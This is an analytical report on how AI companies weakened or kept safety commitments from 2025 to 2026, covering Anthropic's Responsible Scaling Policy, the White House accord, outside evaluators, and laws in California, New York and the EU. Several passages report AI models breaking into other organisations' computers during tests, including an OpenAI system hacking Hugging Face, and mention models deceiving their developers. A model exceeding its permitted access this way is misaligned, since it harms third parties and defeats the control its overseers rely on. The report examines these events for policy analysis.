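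Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, said that if a new model needed stronger security than the company had, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate.

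Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares the two versions.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
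|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a more dangerous model | Pause until they are | No general promise to pause |
| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | Keeps ASL-3, but does not promise the stronger measures it recommends to the industry |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or loses the lead |
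| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay until it is at least as careful as they are |

Williams and Freund point out that the footnote had made the old promise conditional too. But Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and allow itself to relax them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and promises to tighten them if rivals are careful or far behind. The change matters most when Anthropic knows little about its rivals, because the old policy required a pause in that case and the new one does not.

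The new version is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which, according to version 2.2, the policy helped to satisfy. The commitments allow each company to choose its own thresholds, but they contain no exception for a company whose rivals are careless.

Some readers thought the new policy might rule out a voluntary pause, but Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it did not. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises did not cover. This statement of intent is welcome, but outsiders could hardly ever show that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause.

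### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta changed

OpenAI had loosened its framework ten months earlier. Under the first version, OpenAI (2023), the company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings. Before release, a model rated "High" for capability now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The old limit also took safeguards into account, so this is less of a reversal than it sounds. But the old framework defined "medium" for each kind of risk, while OpenAI's own advisers and leaders now decide whether safeguards are sufficient.

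The new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause was one of the main objects of criticism. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more careful than the rival. The last condition offers little protection if the rival has almost no safeguards. The first may be stricter, but it becomes easier to satisfy as the rival's model makes the world more dangerous, because OpenAI's own contribution to the risk then looks small next to the rival's.

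Google DeepMind made a similar change in February 2025. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted them. In its framework of the same month, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted four companies that had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally: Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI.

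Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said in 2026 that they would still support a pause if their competitors, including those in China, stopped too and everyone could verify it, but none offered to stop first.

### Whether the changes were retreat or learning

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cited competition, not a desire for money, as a reason for the change. He told *Time*, as quoted by PC Gamer, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". His explanation closely matches the prediction that a pledge erodes when rivals can easily stay out of it. The company argues that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

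That argument may well be right, but it is also convenient, because a company that accepts it never has to give up its place in the market. Concern for safety and concern for revenue would lead to the same decision here, so we cannot tell from the decision which one motivated the company. Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen, so it changed the promise before the promise had required it to pause.

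Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting and is married to Anthropic's president, gave a reason that has more to do with honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, at great cost. Karnofsky said this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were not dangerous. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can bias the tests that are supposed to trigger it, especially when the company runs those tests itself.

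Anthropic (2026) adds that the thresholds were harder to recognise than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But those tests do not prove that the risk is high, and laboratory trials take so long that a more powerful model is available by the time they finish. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the highest safeguards. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which concluded that nobody can yet reliably protect model weights from the most capable governments.

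These are good reasons to revise a policy written in 2023, when language models were mainly chat programs. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think an honest revision was better than a promise Anthropic would not have kept. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was more critical of the policy but agreed on this point: "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later."

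Anthropic replaced the old promise with regular risk reports and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. The reports come out every three to six months and cover the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. In April 2026 the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to look after its public mission, the power to demand an outside review of those reports. These measures could reveal more than the old policy did. They also cost the company far less than a pause would, and it calls its safety goals public targets rather than hard commitments.

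Anthropic weakened the promises that could have stopped its work and strengthened those that required more reporting. If it had only been learning, one might expect some of the first kind to have become stricter and some of the second kind looser. The pattern fits the condition about cost, but it would also fit if Anthropic had sincerely concluded that pauses by one company do no good. Williams and Freund suggest a further test of sincerity, which is whether a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem is pressing hard for it. They thought Anthropic was doing less than its own argument called for.

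People who had relied on the promise were harmed under either explanation. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and failed to correct that impression. Any employees, customers or legislators who believed this had no way to hold the company to its promise.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest attempt to compare companies' safety practices. Its fourth edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, such as how a company tests for dangerous abilities and how it treats whistleblowers. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

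Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba's cloud division received a D- each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers wrote that the leading companies' retreat from promises to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A few indicators also give companies credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement against developing superintelligence that it organised in October 2025. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights and leave customers to add safety controls.

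These objections weaken the grades more than the finding that companies retreated from their promises. Whether a C+ is a fair mark for Anthropic depends on what the reviewers think a responsible company would do. But anyone can compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to see whether the companies weakened them, and neither company denies the main changes.

### Safeguards that Anthropic added on time

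In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was not certain that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, and its policy required it to act as though the model had. The company has kept the safeguards in place since. It says the policy pushed it to develop better filters, which is plausible, since engineers will probably work harder on a filter if the product cannot launch without it.

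Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The revised standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to systems that handle the model weights. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. That may be true, but the timing makes this a less clear example of a company meeting a standard it had set in advance. Anthropic also says it could apply ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, so the case fits the expectation that companies keep promises they can afford.

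Anthropic kept a smaller promise in February 2026. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 the previous November, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published a report for Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that its main policy did not require one.

### The Pentagon's terms

Military work gave Anthropic more to lose by keeping its promises. Several AI companies had once ruled out such work, but OpenAI deleted a ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons a year later. In July 2025, Anthropic also signed a Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, but it still refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

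In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude without such restrictions. Anthropic refused in the same week that it gave up its promise to pause, and it lost the contract. Almost immediately, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, saying it contained similar limits.

The contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. Gallagher reports that the company's sales were approaching an annual rate of $20 billion in early 2026, so even the full $200 million would have been about 1 percent of that. The Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk was a greater danger because it threatened the company's sales to the many businesses that work for the military.

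The Pentagon had threatened the designation before Anthropic refused, so keeping the promise put revenue at risk, and Anthropic kept it anyway. This is evidence that companies don't always give up a promise when keeping it would lose them money. However, the dispute also brought Claude a wave of new users, which made up for some of the loss. Many of Anthropic's researchers also care about such limits and could easily find work elsewhere, so the company might have lost some of them if it had given in.

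Anthropic's promise to limit military use of Claude was narrower than some supporters may have assumed. According to the Future of Life Institute, journalists asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike in the American campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not violate the company's limits because a person had made the final decision. If Amodei does not know how the military uses Claude, outsiders have little hope of checking whether it stays within those limits.

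### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of them, in virtually every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld it from general sale and gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first.

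The Future of Life Institute also reports that the model could in some cases produce a working attack for less than $50 a run, a price almost any criminal could afford. If so, there was a genuine reason for Anthropic's restriction, though a sceptic might also call it good advertising, because a product sounds powerful when its maker is afraid to sell it.

The restriction conflicted with revenue, but probably only slightly. Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model for about two months. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A delay of that length does less harm to a company that is ahead of its rivals than to one that is behind. Anthropic would also have suffered if criminals had used its model to attack hospitals or banks, much as a chemical company suffers from an explosion at its factory.

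Anthropic restricted Mythos because it judged the model too dangerous to sell freely, not because it had promised to. Its earlier policy had listed hacking as a capability to watch but set no threshold for it, and version 3.0 had removed even that listing. Nothing in the policy would have stopped the company from selling the model freely.

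## What stands behind AI safety promises at the end of 2026

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview voluntarily and could have reversed that decision at any time. By December 2026, some other AI safety promises were harder to drop. Their backing ranged from unenforceable declarations to a European law that lets a regulator fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue.

The declarations have the weakest backing. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google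 and Meta did not sign. In early December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting King Charles hosted in Scotland. They agreed, among other things, to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". It is unclear whether the ten principles bind anyone, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

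### The White House accord

President Trump's administration has preferred making agreements with AI companies to imposing rules on them. In June 2026 he signed an order inviting developers to show national security agencies their models with the strongest hacking abilities before release. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the agencies got no power to block a launch. In August the White House met the leading companies to clear up confusion about how it would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Because the rules are private, outsiders cannot hold companies to them.

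Meanwhile, several companies admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four such cases at Anthropic, as well as incidents at Meta and OpenAI. An OpenAI system hacked the best-known victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (by then part of Musk's company SpaceX) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is less than 400 words long. Each company that trains and releases frontier models agreed to four things, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

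1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around hacking and biological and chemical threats, and that keep them from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
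4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the auditors and from the staff who run the controls, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Most of the accord concerns who checks the controls. It sets no level of risk at which a company must delay or withdraw a model. A company must fix the problems its auditor finds, but the company decides what counts as a problem and when it has been fixed.

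Mark Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, wrote most of the pact. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that he began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before and then sent a draft to the other executives. Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped him gather support. The heads of the companies agreed the text over lunch at the White House. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were there, but neither company signed (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft's missing signature leaves a large gap because the company develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

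Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no other means of enforcing it. Asked about misuse of AI, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. He did not mention the FTC, the agency with the most experience of broken corporate promises.

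A few days later, however, Trump named the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to help lead a new task force on AI (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The FTC could in principle treat a broken promise under the accord as a deceptive practice. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had assessed its controls when none had, the FTC would have a conventional case. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder. The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case, and the president can now dismiss its commissioners at will.

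The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" from AI companies, but did not say how they would respond. One of the leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and other failures. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

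### The deadlines and the five conditions

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six signatories. They agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a plan for its controls. By 31 January 2027 each would have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

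LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, calls them voluntary, which fits the accord better, and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the "critical areas" the controls are meant to monitor are still undefined.

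The table sets the accord against the five conditions under which a pledge tends to erode.

| Condition | The accord in early December 2026 | Not yet known |
|---|---|---|
| Costly to keep | Cheap so far: a team and an auditor cost little for companies of this size | Whether any company will delay a product because of an audit |
| Hard to check | Outsiders can see whether a company names an auditor, but not how well its controls work | Who the auditors will be, what they will examine and what they will publish |
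| Cheap to break or rewrite | No penalty for a breach, and no rule against changing the terms | Whether the task force or the FTC would act |
| Easy for rivals to stay out | Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are outside | Whether staying out gives them any advantage |
| No threat of legislation | Trump opposes new rules, but Democrats take control of Congress in January | Whether Congress can pass a law that he would sign |

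By this reasoning, the companies will probably meet the December deadline, because hiring an auditor is cheap and journalists will ask for the auditor's name. Meeting it would therefore be little evidence that they will keep to the accord once an auditor finds something that would delay a profitable model.

The accord's timing resembles that of the privacy bodies companies founded to head off a law. Eight days before the signing, more than 20 countries called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The accord ends with a statement that it may in time make sense to turn its four steps into law. That may be an honest description of the accord as a first step, or it may give legislators a reason to wait.

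### The case for the voluntary route

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI, while noting that it leaves other questions about governing the technology open. The vice president likewise argues for working with the companies instead of regulating them in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

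Supporters have a good argument about speed. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that technological progress had already made obsolete the legislative proposals a House task force on AI had issued less than two years earlier. A detailed law based on those proposals might have barely covered models that break out of their test environments, whereas executives agreed a text on that problem within about a week. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, made a related point in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He thought companies needed room to innovate in making models safe as well as more capable.

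The accord could also help most at the companies that had done the least. Rugaber and colleagues note that signatories were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. But the signatories' records differed greatly, and xAI and Meta had lagged behind in the Future of Life Institute's index. If both now hire competent auditors, that is an improvement even if Anthropic and OpenAI change nothing. Weak common standards are also easier to agree on. Zuckerberg defended the text as "a start" that the whole industry could agree to, although two of the industry's biggest companies did not agree to it.

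Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked who would punish a company that broke the principles, and pointed out that an audit does not stop an incident. But he also thought that companies could not simply ignore a voluntary code while calls for regulation were growing. The privacy record supports him on both points, since industry bodies responded to the threat of a law and shrank when that threat faded.

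The critics mostly doubt that competing companies can regulate themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, warned that incidents like the recent hacks would do more damage as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation because competition encourages unsafe decisions that harm the public. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, had made a similar criticism of the June order in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026). He welcomed the order as a step in the right direction but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

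Even some signatories were lukewarm. Dario Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. Elon Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". He may not have meant this as criticism, since two weeks earlier he had proposed that rival companies test one another's models before release.

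### Who chooses, pays and edits the auditors

Of the accord's provisions, outside auditing could do the most to meet the condition on checking. But the text does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means, or set out how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its controls and agrees on a narrow scope. The firm tests honestly and writes a favourable report, which customers may take as an endorsement of the whole system, though the most serious risks lay outside the scope. The firm may even have helped design the controls it is judging.

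The text of the accord supports Desai's complaint, though she runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from the stricter standards she recommends. Each signatory chooses its own auditor, and presumably pays it, as websites chose and paid their privacy certifiers. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

Some AI companies have gone further than the accord requires. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

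OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with four groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A delay can matter as much as a deletion, because if an assessor reports a serious flaw two months after a model's release, customers already depend on the model, and withdrawing it costs much more than postponing it would have.

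Payment may be less of a problem for AI evaluators than it was for privacy seals. METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. It therefore would not lose a fee by writing an unwelcome report, but it could lose the access it needs to study frontier models. An evaluator that depends on access has some reason to be tactful even if it takes no money.

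METR is inside Anthropic by invitation, so it has less independence and power than bank examiners do. A bank cannot choose its examiners, limit what they look at or ask them to leave, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change its practices. Still, METR's staff can see things that no outside test would reveal, such as whether the company overrode its own safety team, and they can tell the public. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report, that would itself be news. No privacy certifier had comparable access or the same freedom to embarrass the company it was checking.

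In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed outside evaluation but said that evaluators alone cannot change what a company does. She wanted common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed tests, and a duty to fix what the tests found. Otherwise, she warned, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

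### A standards body like Wall Street's

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for testing frontier models. By September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American securities brokers. Its members fund it, and it can fine them, suspend them or bar them from the business.

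FINRA can do this because of a series of statutes. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers' associations to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and write rules for their members. Joining was voluntary, but the law let members offer one another better prices than they offered outsiders, so staying out was expensive. Since 1983 nearly every brokerage that deals with the public has had to join. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Brokers can appeal a ruling, but they have to stop trading if they resign.

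In privacy regulation, this is called co-regulation. It addresses two of the five conditions, because members face serious penalties for breaking the rules and rivals cannot opt out. It also keeps the main advantage of self-regulation, which is that people who know the industry write the detailed rules.

An AI standards body without a statute would have none of these powers. It could usefully test the models of companies that volunteered and publish the results, but a company that failed could leave, as most members of the early Network Advertising Initiative did. The companies might also violate antitrust law if they agreed to hold back products. Congress could permit such agreements by statute, but it would have to keep a public agency in charge. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body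 should not make the final decision on who may stay in business.

Such a body can have legal power and still miss serious wrongdoing. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering that he was running one of the largest frauds in history, and the SEC missed it too. FINRA also has a century of experience with how brokers cheat to draw on, while testers of AI models have had only a few years, and the models keep changing.

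### How California turns a framework into a duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover, among other subjects, the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the protection of its model weights.

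The law then requires the company to follow its published framework. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This goes further than the FTC's rule against deception, because the attorney general has to show only that the company departed from its framework, not that anyone was misled, and because a large developer cannot avoid the duty by publishing nothing. The law separately prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith.

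However, SB 53 mostly leaves the content of the framework to the company. In an example with invented figures, a developer could promise not to release a model that gives correct help with more than 5 percent of the questions on its biological weapons test, or it could promise "safeguards appropriate to the risk". A new model scores 8 percent, and a delay would cost $200 million. Releasing the model would clearly violate the numerical rule. Under the vague rule, the attorney general would have to prove that the safeguards were inappropriate, and the company could hire experts to testify that they were adequate. As with the FTC's deception rule, the vague wording is legally safer for the company, even if it fully intended to stop at 5 percent.

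A company can also change its rule. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change within 30 days and explain the reason. That makes it harder to rewrite a rule quietly, as Google did with its privacy policy in 2016, but a company willing to defend a weaker framework in public may still adopt one. The law therefore deters companies from breaking a promise more than from rewriting it.

There is little evidence yet that California's SB 53 has made safety frameworks vaguer. Google DeepMind and OpenAI loosened theirs in early 2025, before the law passed. Two months after it took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic had already separated its legal duties from its voluntary ones. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet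 the state's requirements, and described the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Splitting the two lets a company be more ambitious in the voluntary document, because departing from it does not automatically break the law. It also means the promises the public knows best may not be the ones California can enforce.

The fine is small. In the example above, a $1 million penalty, even if it were certain, would equal half a percent of the cost of delay, though the attorney general might count several violations. SB 53 probably does more by making breaches easier to discover. It protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. These protections could have helped in a case like OpenAI's promise of computing power, where the evidence came from insiders.

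Companies must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the definition is narrow, covering mostly incidents that injure or kill people and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. If a model breaks into another company's computers during a test without hurting anyone, the incident may fall outside the definition.

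### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The first prominent allegation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous, and under the new law that reply became a legal defence. The ambiguity helped OpenAI, since clearer wording would have left it less room to argue.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the Midas Project's complaint is not known to have led to a case. Private plaintiffs have to rely on other laws. After the Hugging Face hack, the law firm Gerstein Harrow and the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology brought a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Duball, they allege that the hack violated California's law against unauthorised access to computers. They cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying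 the system acted on its own.

If the plaintiffs win, the damages could matter more than SB 53's fines, because a company would owe money for the harm its model did, whatever its framework said. This liability gives a company no reason to make its promises vaguer. But it comes only after the harm, and a court has not yet decided whether the old computer crime law applies to a model that nobody instructed to break in.

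### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsors originally wanted to prohibit the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025 drops that prohibition and follows California in requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York gives developers less time than California does to report an incident, and it is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee the law.

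The EU has gone further with its AI Act, which imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many tasks. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including large-scale accidents and loss of control. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

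| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duty on large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
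| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

The Act states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the detail. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

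Meta must still meet the Act's obligations, at least for models it offers in Europe, so refusing to sign the code freed it only from the code's method of meeting them. Microsoft, by contrast, avoided the White House accord's obligations by not signing. A rival therefore saves much less by staying out of the code than by staying out of the accord, which addresses one of the hardest problems for a voluntary pledge.

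The code also contains something close to the promise that several American companies have abandoned. Its signatories agree to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria, but these must include measurable levels of capability, and the company must explain them to the Commission's AI Office. The code makes no general exception for a company whose competitors are careless. A company can change its framework, so it could still try to weaken its criteria, but a public authority with the power to fine it would read the new version.

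It is unclear how strictly the Commission will use that power, which is only a few months old. The EU's experience with tracking cookies shows that a large maximum fine does not ensure compliance. Regulators have fewer frontier AI developers to watch than websites, which should help. But judging whether a company has correctly estimated the danger of a new model is much harder than checking whether a website sets tracking cookies.

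### Federal bills and the fight over state laws

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, and it has repeatedly considered stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, so developers still had to obey California's SB 53 a year later.

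Some companies would now accept a federal version of the state laws. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint based on what it called "reverse federalism", under which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into a national framework. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, the same week (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A company that already has to follow California's law loses little if Congress adopts something similar. If Congress also overrides the states, the company gains a single set of rules, and stricter state laws passed later would have no effect. Much the same trade has divided Congress over privacy.

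OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to have outside evaluators embedded in their work. What Anthropic and OpenAI now do voluntarily would become mandatory for them and their competitors. This would suit both companies because they already bear the cost, but that isn't a reason to oppose it. Whether such a law would protect the public depends largely on who appoints the evaluators and what happens when they find a problem. The White House accord left both questions open.

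None of these proposals had become law by early December. Johnson said after the White House lunch that consensus had been "elusive", and Trump promised the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth. The Democratic victory in the November elections has revived interest in legislation. According to LaCasse, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked Congress in an open letter on 4 December to act immediately and create a separate AI regulator to enforce rules on the major developers. Trump could veto such a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, so it would need many Republican votes.

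## How far AI safety resembles online privacy

Supporters of an AI law often cite the internet as a warning. Three weeks after the first White House commitments, Linda Griffin, who runs public policy at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, wrote in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (2023) that without penalties or a watchdog, the promise of AI safety was "nothing more than a handshake agreement". She cited decades of companies ignoring their own rules, and objected that academics and civil society groups had almost no part in the talks. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), most of which seems to date from 2018, also argues that voluntary principles cannot protect human rights because they bind nobody. It quotes a warning about "ethics washing", in which companies talk about ethics to avoid regulation.

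Griffin does not say which features of the early internet matter for AI. One way to fill in her argument is this:

1. Privacy pledges tended to erode where they met the five conditions.
2. These conditions caused the erosion.
3. AI safety pledges meet the same conditions.
4. Nothing about AI stops the conditions from having the same effect.
5. So AI safety pledges will tend to erode too.

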